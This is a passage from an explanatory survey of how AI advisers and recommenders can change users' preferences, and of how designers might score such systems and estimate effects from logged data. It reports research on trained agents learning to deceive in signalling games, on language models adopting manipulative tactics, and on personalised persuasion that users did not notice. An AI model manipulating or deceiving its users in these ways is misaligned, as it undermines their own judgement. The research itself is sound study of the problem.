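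Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition. Besides being subtle and manipulable, the delicate part of the world must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, a computer system that makes users type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

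Path-specific objectives suit delicate things that are stable. Political views might qualify, because people already encounter attempts to influence their views from many directions and most can think critically. But a recommender scored by the user's present views would still radicalise the user if the articles they currently find most interesting had that effect, even though changing the user's views would not raise its score.

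A single harmful example is enough to prove instability, but nothing comparable can prove stability. Farquhar and colleagues regard stability as a matter of degree that designers have to study case by case. The random recommender is one useful test because it has no incentives. If people's interests drift when they use it, removing incentives from a better recommender won't be enough to stop the drift.

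### Locking in old preferences

Scoring by recorded preferences can also keep people holding preferences they would have given up. In their later paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues return to Bob, who can become a conspiracy theorist and then recover. If the system records Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he loses interest, it will show him more and draw him back, because it still scores them by his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient endorsed at the first session but might have come to question.

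Asking Bob again every year might not free him. After a year of conspiracy theories, he would probably ask for more.

Scoring can also reward a system for preventing a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a person who initially cares only about the score and delivering soups. In their model, doing a task makes the person enjoy it more. If the person puts an onion in a pot, they will start to enjoy that job and may then deliver fewer soups. Scoring the robot by the person's initial preferences therefore rewards it for keeping the person away from the onions, even when using them would help the team.

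Farquhar and colleagues' stricter objective would remove this reason, because in their modified model, handling onions never changes what the person enjoys. The robot would still plan for someone who likes delivering soups, but it would gain nothing by preserving that preference.

Using "natural" preferences instead of frozen ones solves part of the problem. If Bob would have recovered without the system, the system scores its recommendations by the preferences of the recovered Bob. But the method gives no credit for improvements that only the adviser could bring about. If a saver would never have learned to care about fees without the adviser, an adviser scored this way scores no higher for teaching them to care.

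Both methods can also ignore justified complaints. In the earlier clickbait example, a trusting reader gave 3 points to each real news story and 5 to the first piece of clickbait, but nothing to any clickbait after that. Suppose the baseline is a service that shows only news, so the reader would have stayed trusting. By that trusting reader's preferences, ten pieces of clickbait score 50 and ten news stories score 30, although the actual reader would give the clickbait only 5 points in total. Carroll and colleagues find that frozen and natural preferences both favour clickbait here. A designer who ignores the reader's later reactions because the system caused them loses the evidence that the system treated the reader badly.

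### The reluctant poet

An adviser scored by someone's original preferences can still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life.

An assistant scored by Derek's initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, because the original Derek would approve. The new Derek rates his life at −10 at every step. Scoring by his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without the assistant, leads to the same result. That Derek would never have become a poet and learned to hate it, so he would still want to be one, and the assistant would still score well for keeping the actual Derek at it.

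The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, and would score equally well if he loved being a poet. It changes him because satisfying his original wish requires a life that changes him. Less dramatic advice could have the same effect. A careers adviser might help someone get the demanding job they asked for, and five years in it might change their values.

One could object that the assistant is right to help, since people often knowingly choose hard lives and Derek expected to be unhappy. Carroll and colleagues call the outcome undesirable but say that readers may disagree. Either way, an adviser whose advice is scored by uninfluenced preferences may still change its users.

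Farquhar and colleagues' objective might avoid the problem, depending on what the designers count as delicate. If Derek's motivation is delicate, encouragement has no effect on it in the modified model, so the assistant has no reason to encourage him. If only his enjoyment of poetry is delicate, he becomes a poet and stays enthusiastic in the modified model, so the assistant encourages him.

### Advice that works only through influence

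Designers could avoid such cases by declaring the user's whole mind delicate, but an adviser can help only by influencing that mind. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the benefit and the drawback in two small games.

In the first, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack it only if it is weak. The agent defends or retreats, and the opponent sees which. The agent gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. An ordinary agent learns to defend every time, so the opponent mistakes weak agents for strong ones and never attacks. This earns the agent 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.8 for honest behaviour. With a path-specific objective, training ignores the agent's effect on the opponent and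 rewards only doing what suits its type, so the agent learns to be honest.

The second game is closer to advice. The agent knows a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a message to a player who has to guess it. The agent usually does best if the player guesses correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more by misleading the player. An ordinary agent learns to lie then. A path-specific agent learns nothing, because it can earn points only by influencing the guess, and its objective excludes that influence. Every message scores the same, as it did for the fund adviser when its designers treated the saver's entire state of mind as delicate.

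Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful behaviour in both games with a different method, called shielding. It starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better-scoring one only if a check finds no deception. The check flags cases in which the agent intentionally affects the other player's decision while that player has a false belief that the agent does not share, so it allows honest influence. But the check has to cover every possible situation, which is easy in a game with a handful of them and would be impossible for open-ended conversation. The check would also miss an adviser that changed people's tastes without telling them anything false.

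### Little work on language models yet

No one seems to have trained a language model to score its advice by the preferences its users would have had. Farquhar and colleagues mention difficulties that are especially serious for conversation. Designers need a causal diagram of the user, a way to observe the user's state of mind, and a decision about which parts of it to protect. In a simulated news service, a table of numbers can represent every reader's interests, but a single chatbot reply can inform, reassure and persuade someone at once.

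The closest recent work applies a similar idea to the model's own statements. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) want a language model to report what it believes even under pressure from a user, while still changing its answer in response to real evidence. Their method adjusts the model's internal activity, using what the same model would report without the pressure as a reference. This counterfactual is about the model and does not involve the user's preferences. When they trained a model only to resist pressure, it also resisted new kinds of pressure, but its score for responding to evidence fell to 0.01. Like the agent in the guessing game, it lost useful influence along with harmful influence.

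In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a causal influence diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as the task goes on. The diagram might help the model notice a risk to the user, but it doesn't change what training rewards.

Recent tests suggest that incentives affect manipulation by AI models. *CogManip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 used a different mix of manipulative tactics when its instructions included a goal such as steering the user towards an option or making the user more dependent. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares several leading models across six tasks and finds that they responded to incentives built into how a task worked, but that stating an incentive in the prompt was not enough to make them follow it. Telling a chatbot to respect what its users originally wanted may therefore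 achieve much less than changing what it is rewarded for.

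## Whose preferences should judge the adviser's influence

Before developers can change what an adviser's reward depends on, they have to decide whose approval should earn it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If she has simply changed her mind, there are reasons to follow either instruction. In another version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

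### Two arguments

The argument for a counterfactual target lets the original Alice judge:

1. An adviser should not shape the standard by which people judge it.
2. Only uninfluenced preferences escape its shaping.
3. Uninfluenced preferences should therefore be the standard.

The argument for an interventional target starts from the purpose of advice:

1. People seek advice in order to be changed by it.
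2. A standard fixed beforehand cannot give credit for what they learn.
3. Their evaluation after the advice must therefore count.

The interventional conclusion is the more modest of the two, because it gives the later Alice a say without making her the only judge.

### Can a user's own preferences escape influence?

Taken literally, the ban on shaping the standard is too strict. A good piano teacher changes how a pupil hears music, and few people would mind that the pupil may think better of the teacher as a result. People would mind, though, if the teacher could earn more by lowering pupils' standards than by improving their playing. The ban is more plausible as a rule that an adviser should not be rewarded merely for changing the standard by which it is judged.

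Users can't be relied on to enforce such a rule themselves. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI agent that argued for a particular outcome. When the agent used personal information to tailor its case, the odds that users' rankings changed were 2.0 to 2.5 times as high, depending on the measure. Nearly all the measures of how users evaluated the agent showed no corresponding change. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary assistance. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to describe the long-run danger that a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences, so that the system appears to be serving their wishes.

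The claim that uninfluenced preferences are the only thing the adviser cannot shape is harder to defend. The adviser cannot shape the payout of an index fund either. And "uninfluenced" preferences are free only of this adviser's influence, since advertising, habit and other AI systems have already shaped them.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the example famous, considered telling the director to give customers what they would choose on their own. They rejected this as incoherent because the food has to be in some order and customers' choices depend on that order. Recommender systems have the same problem. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as "doing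 nothing", which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

If a chatbot stays silent, its users will still act on whatever influenced them earlier. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which opinionated AI writing assistance changed both the views people expressed in their text and their later attitudes. If those people then talk to a different company's chatbot, its developers will record the new attitudes as uninfluenced. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which losing access to Facebook made people less politically polarised and increased their reported well-being. A news adviser that judged its work by Facebook users' existing views would be using a standard that Facebook had helped to form.

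The baseline is also gradually lost as people come to rely on advisers. Withholding today's message doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones, so if a woman has asked the same chatbot about money for ten years, its developers can no longer observe her uninfluenced preferences. They could estimate them from people who have never used an adviser, but such people may become rare and may differ from her in other ways. No one seems to have measured how quickly the baseline is lost.

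Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that suits the setting. For an educational system, they would compare the pupil's development with what would happen under a human tutor. This is sensible, but human tutors also change their pupils, so the baseline represents acceptable influence rather than no influence, and someone has to decide what is acceptable.

Even a perfectly measured baseline may be a poor standard for judging an adviser's influence. Kanwal and Tran point out that comparing an adviser with no intervention is appropriate for limiting manipulation, but insufficient where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If a compulsive gambler asks a chatbot how to pay for his next bet, a reply that talks him out of it may score badly by the preferences he had when he asked. Silence isn't a safe alternative when someone is about to take a dangerous combination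 of medicines. The adviser wouldn't influence that person, but its developers would still have chosen to let them go ahead.

### Do people want to be changed?

Heitzig's point that people usually consult an oracle in order to be influenced is clearly true of beliefs. Someone who asks which of two funds is cheaper hopes to change a belief, or at least make it firmer, but it doesn't follow that they want their taste for risk to change.

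*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who had described in their own words how an AI language model should behave. Of the 282 answers that mentioned an AI system influencing its users or being biased, 265 were against it, 12 were for it and 5 were mixed. The opponents, 18% of the whole sample, mostly objected because they wanted to make their own decisions or because they distrusted the designers, companies, governments or religious bodies that might slant the AI's answers.

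These figures don't show that the other 82% would welcome influence. Respondents weren't asked about it, and their answers averaged only 40 words, so they reflect what came to mind first. The category also combines influence with bias, so the share who object to influence as such could be well below 18%. Nearly half of respondents (49%) asked for truthfulness, and true information changes what people believe and choose. The survey suggests that many people want an adviser to inform them and that a sizeable minority don't want it to push a view.

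The other interventional premise is that learning cannot count as a benefit under a standard fixed beforehand. This is true only if the standard fixes people's beliefs as well as their values. The uninfluenced preferences in the three-fund example fixed both, so the informative message scored below silence.

A person's later evaluation deserves some weight when they have learned something. But an adviser can also manufacture that evaluation, as Alice's assistant did by calming her fears.

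### When every judge favours a different message

Carroll and colleagues define a situation as normatively ambiguous if no policy is best when judged from every state of mind the person could reach. The three-fund example is as ambiguous as possible. The table uses the same choice shares and ratings as before, but savers in each state of mind judge the results of all three messages.

| Judges | Silence | Informative message | Persuasive message |
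|---|---|---|---|
| Savers who heard nothing | 6.6 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Informed savers | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Persuaded savers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 11.1 |

Each group gives its highest score to the message that shaped its preferences, so whichever message the adviser sends, the people who received it will agree that it was the right one.

One compromise is to average the three verdicts, which favours the informative message over persuasion by 5.7 to 5.4. But if persuaded savers rated fund C at 14 instead of 12, persuasion would win by 6.0 to 5.7. An adviser could therefore sway the average by making the savers it persuades more enthusiastic.

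### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system whose actions can change the person who judges it. One of these, the final objective, judges every step by the person's state of mind at the end. People often understand their choices better in retrospect, but this objective gives the system the whole period to shape that final state of mind. In the case of Derek, the reluctant poet, the best policy under this objective keeps him at poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. Once he stops, his old ambition returns, so he approves of a period that he hated living through.

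The constrained objective maximises the person's rating at each moment, but allows only policies under which their state of mind develops with the same probabilities as it would if the adviser did nothing. This rules out influence by definition. Because a state of mind includes beliefs, the constraint also prevents the adviser from correcting a mistake about fees, so it leaves very little room for advice.

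For the privileged objective, designers choose one state of mind and judge everything by its preferences, which works well if they choose well. The last objective in the table rules out any policy that is worse than inaction by the preferences of at least one reachable state of mind.

The table shows what the best policy does under each objective. Diana is the tired user whom an AI personal trainer could nudge into exercising. Bob starts with no interest in conspiracy theories, and the reader of the news service starts out trusting it.

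| Objective | Who judges | Convert Bob, or nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? | Show clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person at each moment | yes | no | only at the last step |
| Final | the person at the end | yes | yes | no |
| Initial | the person at the start | no | yes | yes |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would be without the system | no | yes | yes |
| Constrained | the person at each moment, with no influence allowed | no | no | no |
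| Myopic | the person now, about the next step only | no | yes | yes, until the reader is disillusioned |
| Privileged | one state of mind that the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | every reachable state of mind, each with a veto | no | no | no |

Bob and Diana are in the same column because their cases have the same mathematical structure, so an adviser following a single formula cannot both leave Bob alone and get Diana off the sofa. Designers could privilege a different state of mind in each case, but they would then be making the moral judgement themselves. Carroll and colleagues, who draw on Derek Parfit's philosophical work on changing desires, suspect that no definitive standard exists.

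The constrained and veto rules avoid every obvious disaster in the table, but only by recommending inaction each time.

### Giving every state of mind a veto

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable state of mind considers it at least as good as inaction. For a single message, the condition is

E[u(D(m); θ)] ≥ E[u(D(∅); θ)] for every reachable θ.

The system picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on for one state of mind without doing worse for another. Inaction always passes, so the system always has at least one policy to choose from.

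In the three-fund example, that answer is silence. Savers who heard nothing veto the informative message because they score it at 6.2 and silence at 6.6. They would accept it only if they already rated fund A at least as highly as B. The rule therefore blocks the message for the people who need it, those who prefer the worse fund because they don't know about its fees.

Persuaded savers also have a veto, even if the adviser never persuades anyone. They rate A and B equally, so they don't object to the informative message. They would block it if they rated A slightly below B. Designers could deny the veto to savers whose state of mind only manipulation can produce, but they would first have to define manipulation, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

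The rule can also permit influence that makes someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every possible version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the rule allows the scare. But Charlie used to rate his situation at −1, and after the scare he rates it at −5 because he is anxious. Each version compares one unit with two from its own point of view, and none of these comparisons includes the harm of becoming anxious.

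Economists have tried a similar approach to choices that depend on how someone presents the options. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel under which a planner respects a person's preference between two options only if the presentation doesn't affect it. Infante and colleagues call this criterion "rather unhelpful" because it gives no guidance wherever presentation matters. For an adviser, the unanimity rule is more useful as a warning. If the person would approve of a message in every state of mind they could reach, the case for sending it is strong. If their approval would depend on their state of mind, the designers have a moral decision to make, and Carroll and colleagues suggest they might reconsider whether to build the system.

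### Correcting beliefs and keeping values

A middle position gives the user credit for learning without letting the adviser choose the user's values. Split the state of mind θ into beliefs b and values w. The adviser then sends the message that maximises

E[u(D(m); b*, w(∅)) | x],

where b* stands for accurate beliefs and w(∅) for the values the user would have had without advice. This is a version of the privileged objective in which the judge is the original user, but better informed.

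In the three-fund example, letting beliefs change while tastes stay fixed already ranked the informative message above silence, but it could still reward persuasion that works through false beliefs. Requiring the beliefs to be accurate prevents this. If the informative message gives savers accurate beliefs and doesn't change their values, the informed savers are the right judges, and they score persuasion at only 2.7. They give it a low score whether it works by falsely promising riches or by giving savers a taste for thrills, because they share neither the false belief nor the new taste.

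Kanwal and Tran propose a related safeguard, which requires that an adviser's influence not be expected to increase the error in any belief that shapes the user's preferences. They apply this only to factual errors, not moral disagreements. Beliefs can strongly affect preferences. In their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed which kind of education the students preferred.

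Someone still has to decide which beliefs are accurate. Fees are easy to check, but career prospects are not. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people who ask for truthfulness mean different things by it. Some want expert consensus, others want to see all sides and decide for themselves, and a few want unpopular claims that they think others suppress.

An adviser can also steer users whose beliefs are accurate. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate, balanced and unbiased and still lead the user towards whatever benefits an advertiser. Suppose the informed judge would rate two funds equally and one of them pays the chatbot's owner a commission. The chatbot could send every saver to that fund without lowering its score, because the formula penalises it for leading savers to a worse choice but not for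 making the choice for them.

### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have long suggested that a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew more. In Peter Railton's version, a fully informed and rational counterpart considers what the actual person, with all their limitations, should want. This "ideal adviser" may recommend something that would not suit the adviser. For example, a saver who panics whenever prices fall may be better off in a stable fund, even though her calmer counterpart would buy shares.

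Similarly, Sunstein and Thaler say that policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They accept that people decide badly when they lack attention, information or self-control. Infante and colleagues call the general method preference purification, which means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without them.

Infante and colleagues accept that this can work when there is an objective ranking. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. The choice between index funds in the chatbot experiment also had an objective ranking, but other choices don't. In one experiment, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12.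 An adviser could therefore change many people's decisions at a price of $5 just by describing the mug as already theirs. Neither group lacked facts about the mug, so correcting their beliefs doesn't tell us which valuation is right.

Purification assumes that people have consistent preferences beneath these reactions. Infante and colleagues object that this pictures a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. They ask readers to imagine Joe, an ordinary man except that he has perfect information, intelligence and self-control, and to consider whether the position of a cream cake on a cafeteria counter would still affect him. It might, because wanting the cake more when it is in front of him need not be an error that better reasoning would correct.

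*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on flawless reasoning. This answers the complaint about psychology, but consistency alone doesn't determine which valuation of the mug to use, because a student could consistently value it at $3.12 or at $7.12.

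The same problem arises with larger decisions. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who was automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. Suppose she would have become equally attached to an expensive plan if she had been automatically enrolled in that instead. Mary would then approve of whichever default she was given, so her judgement couldn't help an adviser decide between them.

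### When learning changes what someone values

The middle position requires a model in which someone's beliefs can change while their values stay fixed. Some experiences may make this impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love, that teach people something they could learn in no other way and also change their core preferences.

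A woman might ask a chatbot whether to have a child. The chatbot can tell her about the medical risks and the cost of childcare, but she can't fully know what loving her own child is like until she has one, and by then her values will probably have changed. The formula requires a judge who has this knowledge and still has her old values. Such a person may not exist, whereas in the mobile game with the mace, such players were only missing from the data, and a better experiment might have found some.

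Asking her later doesn't settle the matter either. She might be unable to imagine life without her child if she becomes a mother, and equally glad of her freedom if she doesn't. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion gives no unique answer for choices like this, because people may be happy either way. They think comparing welfare directly might still decide some cases, although it is doubtful whether two such different lives can be measured on one scale.

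Kanwal and Tran recommend that an adviser unsure of someone's preferences keep that person's options open. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to have a child, this helps only for a while, because she may lose the option if she waits too long. The chatbot's developers could instead reward it for the parts of its answer that they can check, such as the medical risks, and leave her decision out of the reward.

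## What logged data can and cannot reveal

Developers can train an adviser only on scores they can calculate, whoever they choose as the judge. Most companies already have logs from an earlier version of their adviser, and new experiments take time and money, so it matters how much they can learn from the logs. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value under stated assumptions. If a quantity isn't identifiable from a company's logs, collecting more logs of the same kind won't determine it.

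### Reweighting past results

The rating and outcome targets are the easiest to estimate because both concern what happens after a message, and the log has examples of this. However, a new policy would send its messages to different people, which complicates the estimates.

Suppose an adviser has served 1,000 beginners and 1,000 experienced investors. It explained the fees to a random 80% of the beginners and a random 20% of the experienced investors, and stayed silent with the rest. After the explanation, 60% of beginners and 90% of experienced investors chose the better fund. If the adviser had explained the fees to everyone, about 75% would have chosen the better fund. But only 66% of the 1,000 people who got the explanation chose it, because 800 of them were beginners.

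Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability with which the logging policy sent that message to that person. Each of the 480 beginners who chose well counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each of the 180 experienced investors who did so counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The total is 600 + 900 = 1,500 out of 2,000, which is the correct 75%. Joachims and colleagues give the general formula. If π₀ is the logging policy, π the new policy and rᵢ the result in row i of n rows, the estimated average result of the new policy is

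(1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(mᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(mᵢ | xᵢ).

The method needs the probabilities but not the reasons behind them. If the log recorded 0.8 or 0.2 for each person but left out their experience, the estimate would still be right. If it recorded neither, the developers could only use the overall probability of 0.5 and would get 66% again. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (Sato, Takemori and colleagues, 2020) derives the size of this error for any wrong set of probabilities.

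### Overlap, hidden confounding and rare messages

Weighting cannot make up for results that never occurred. If the old adviser had never explained fees to experienced investors, the log would contain nothing about how they respond to that explanation. The share of all investors who would choose well after hearing it could then be anywhere from 30%, if none of the experienced ones did, to 80%, if all of them did. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring the logging policy to give every message of interest a positive probability in every kind of situation. A chatbot that always sends its highest-scoring reply fails this condition, however many conversations its owner records.

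Hidden confounding occurs when something missing from the log affected both the message and the result. For example, human financial advisers might recommend a risky fund mainly to clients who sound calm, without recording how the clients sounded. Calm clients may also do better in any fund because they don't sell in a panic, which would make the risky fund look better than it is. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) points out that data can show whether overlap holds but not whether there is hidden confounding. A company can avoid hidden confounding by having its own software set the probabilities and draw the message at random, because it then knows everything that affected the message.

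A different problem is that rare messages make estimates erratic. Suppose the old adviser sent a certain message with probability 0.01 in each of 1,000 conversations. The developers expect ten examples, each with a weight of 100. If there happen to be 15, and 12 of those users choose well, the estimate is 1,200 out of 1,000, or 120%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows gives a more sensible 80%. Developers can also cap the weights, but a cap of 50 would halve the estimate on average. Or they can train a model to predict the results and use the weights only to correct its errors. Joachims and colleagues note that such methods make estimates less erratic but usually introduce some bias.

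These problems are worse for chatbots than for systems that choose from a short list. A chatbot rarely writes the same hundred words twice, so any particular reply has a tiny probability. The ratios also multiply over a conversation. If each of ten replies is twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the conversation gets a weight of 1,024.

Developers can get more usable numbers by grouping replies into kinds, such as "explains the fees" and "recommends B". They must then assume that differences within a group don't matter, which Luo and colleagues call the absence of hidden variations of a treatment. This is part of a standard assumption that also requires that advice to one person doesn't affect another person's result. This second condition is reasonable for small savers buying an index fund, but not for a profit forecast that all of a company's investors read.

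Another problem with the rating target is that many users never leave a rating. The weights correct for who received a message but not for who chose to rate it. If pleased users are more likely to respond, a message that delights a few people and bores the rest will look better than it is. Developers have to either collect ratings from a random sample of users or assume that users who left no rating felt much the same as those who did.

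Even a good estimate of the effect of single messages may not predict the effect of a new policy that runs for years. The log records how current users respond. If the new adviser gradually makes them more eager to trade, their later responses will come from states of mind that are rare in the log.

### What people choose without advice

The unaided-choice target requires examples of choices that people made when the adviser was silent. An adviser that is silent in a random 5% of 1,000 cases provides about 50. If 60% of those people choose fund B, the standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

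√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

The standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Reducing it to 2 points would take 600 silent cases, or 12,000 cases in total at the same rate of silence.

A log is much less useful if the system gave advice in every case. Suppose a chatbot recommended B to every user and 80% bought it. The share who would have bought B without the recommendation could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the recommendation never put anyone off B, that share could still be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

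Some companies have records from before they introduced an adviser, and the learning-from-mistakes rule for hiring software relies on such records. Comparing them with later choices isolates the adviser's effect only if nothing else has changed. A randomised holdout, in which some users get no advice for a period, avoids that assumption. A month-long holdout also measures something different from withholding a single message, because its users have gone a month without the adviser's influence.

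Without a holdout, researchers can sometimes find a natural experiment, an event that changes who sees a recommendation for reasons unrelated to what those people want. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used this approach to study Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" links. The often-repeated estimate that 75% of clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway comes from this study.

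In their example, someone shopping for winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat. The log records the click as a success for the recommender, but a person who needs gloves may also need a hat and might have searched for one anyway. If so, the link only saved the shopper some effort, and the researchers call the click a convenience click. They wanted to separate these from causal clicks, where the shopper would not have looked at the product without the link.

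Researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. For example, an author's television appearance might send many people to one book without making them look for the recommended book. Any extra clicks on the recommended product are then probably due to the recommendation link.

For example, suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, so at least 9 of them, or 75%, would have happened anyway.

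The real data covered 2.1 million users over nine months and contained 4,774 such surges, of which about 4,300 met the requirement for steady demand. The causal rate was also about 3%, and Sharma, Hofman and Watts concluded that "at least 75%" of the click-throughs "would likely occur" without recommendations. The 75% figure applies to page visits, not purchases, which the researchers could not see. It covers only one type of recommendation on one site in 2013 and 2014, for people who had installed a particular browser toolbar. People who arrive during a surge may be less inclined to browse than ordinary visitors, in which case 75% is too high.

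A randomised holdout on a Latin American shopping site gives some independent support. According to the same paper, the site's operators withheld recommendations from some of 600,000 users for a month in 2012, and found that recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. Studies that only count clicks have attributed roughly 10–30% of the activity on various sites to recommenders.

### Uplift

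A recommendation's uplift is the difference it makes to what someone does. Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, shows why a company that wants uplift shouldn't choose its recommender by counting purchases of recommended items. The table covers simulated shoppers based on real shopping data. The simulation included what each shopper would do with and without each recommendation, so the true uplift was known.

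| Recommender | Bought if recommended | Bought if not recommended | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 18.7% | 15.7% | 3.0 points |
| Trained for uplift | 14.0% | 10.5% | 3.5 points |
| Matches similar users with and without the recommendation | 13.6% | 8.5% | 5.1 points |

The conventional recommender had the best sales figures for its recommended items and the smallest effect, because it mostly recommended what people were going to buy anyway. In a second simulation, based on film ratings, users responded to 31% of the films another conventional recommender picked, but would have responded to 49% of them without the recommendations.

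Weighting can also recover the average uplift from real logs. Sato, Takemori and colleagues give each row the value

ZY/P − (1 − Z)Y/(1 − P),

where Z is 1 if the system recommended the item and 0 otherwise, Y is 1 if the person bought it and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability of the recommendation. Take someone who will buy an item whatever happens, and let P be 0.2. The row has the value 5 one time in five and −1.25 the other four times, so it averages zero, which is the correct uplift for this person. A single row is almost meaningless, and it takes many of them to get a reliable average.

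Companies can also compare two recommenders by giving each to a random group of users. Sato proves that this test ranks them by uplift if the company counts everything users buy, not only recommended items. The test needs many users because some people buy more than others. Sato's alternative is to show each user a random mixture of both recommenders' lists and track the omitted items too. This measures the effect of leaving out one item, but users still see other recommendations, so it doesn't measure what they would do with no recommender.

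A method called "causal" doesn't necessarily estimate uplift. In *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023) distinguish uplift methods from unbiased recommenders, which estimate whether a person would like an item if they saw it. A shopper may love an item that they would certainly have found without help, so recommending it may have little uplift.

Training an adviser for uplift in sales uses the same data as the unaided-choice target but encourages almost the opposite behaviour, because the adviser is rewarded only when people buy something they wouldn't have bought anyway. It gets full reward for talking someone into a purchase they will regret, but none for saving a shopper the trouble of a search. This objection mostly disappears if developers instead measure uplift in an independent outcome, such as savers' returns.

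### How many people did the advice move?

As Ana's case showed, an experiment gives only a range for how often advice changed someone's choice. Suppose 60% of users choose B without advice and 80% choose it when the adviser recommends it. The table shows the two ends of that range for every 100 users.

| | Advice never backfires | Advice backfires as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose B either way | 60 | 40 |
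| Moved to B | 20 | 40 |
| Moved away from B | 0 | 20 |
| Never choose B | 20 | 0 |

Both columns produce the same experimental results, so we can conclude from those results only that the adviser moved between 20% and 40% of users to B. If the advice moved no one away from B, the figure is exactly 20%.

Whether this matters depends on how the developers score the adviser. Suppose B is the better fund. If each person moved to B adds 1 point and each person moved away subtracts 1, both columns give a score of 20. But the developers might think it worse to talk someone out of a good choice than to leave a bad one uncorrected, and subtract 3 points for each person moved away. The score is then 20 in the first column and 40 − 60 = −20 in the second, so the developers can't tell from the experiment whether the advice is better than silence.

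Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general result about scores like these. They study losses (scores to minimise) that depend on what would have happened under every option as well as on what did happen. With overlap and no hidden confounding, data identify the difference in average loss between any two decision rules if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome, plus possibly a term that does not depend on the decision. Their main example of a non-additive loss is a version of the medical principle "do no harm", under which killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died.

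Additive losses can still express useful ideas about alternatives. In another of their medical examples, a doctor pays a penalty for an invasive treatment if a milder one would have worked. Developers could penalise pushy advice the same way. Suppose 60% of savers choose the better fund after silence, 75% after an explanation and 80% after a hard sell. The adviser earns 1 point for each good choice but loses 0.1 for every gentler approach that would also have led that saver to choose well. Per 100 savers, the scores are:

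- silence: 60
- explanation: 75 − 0.1 × 60 = 69
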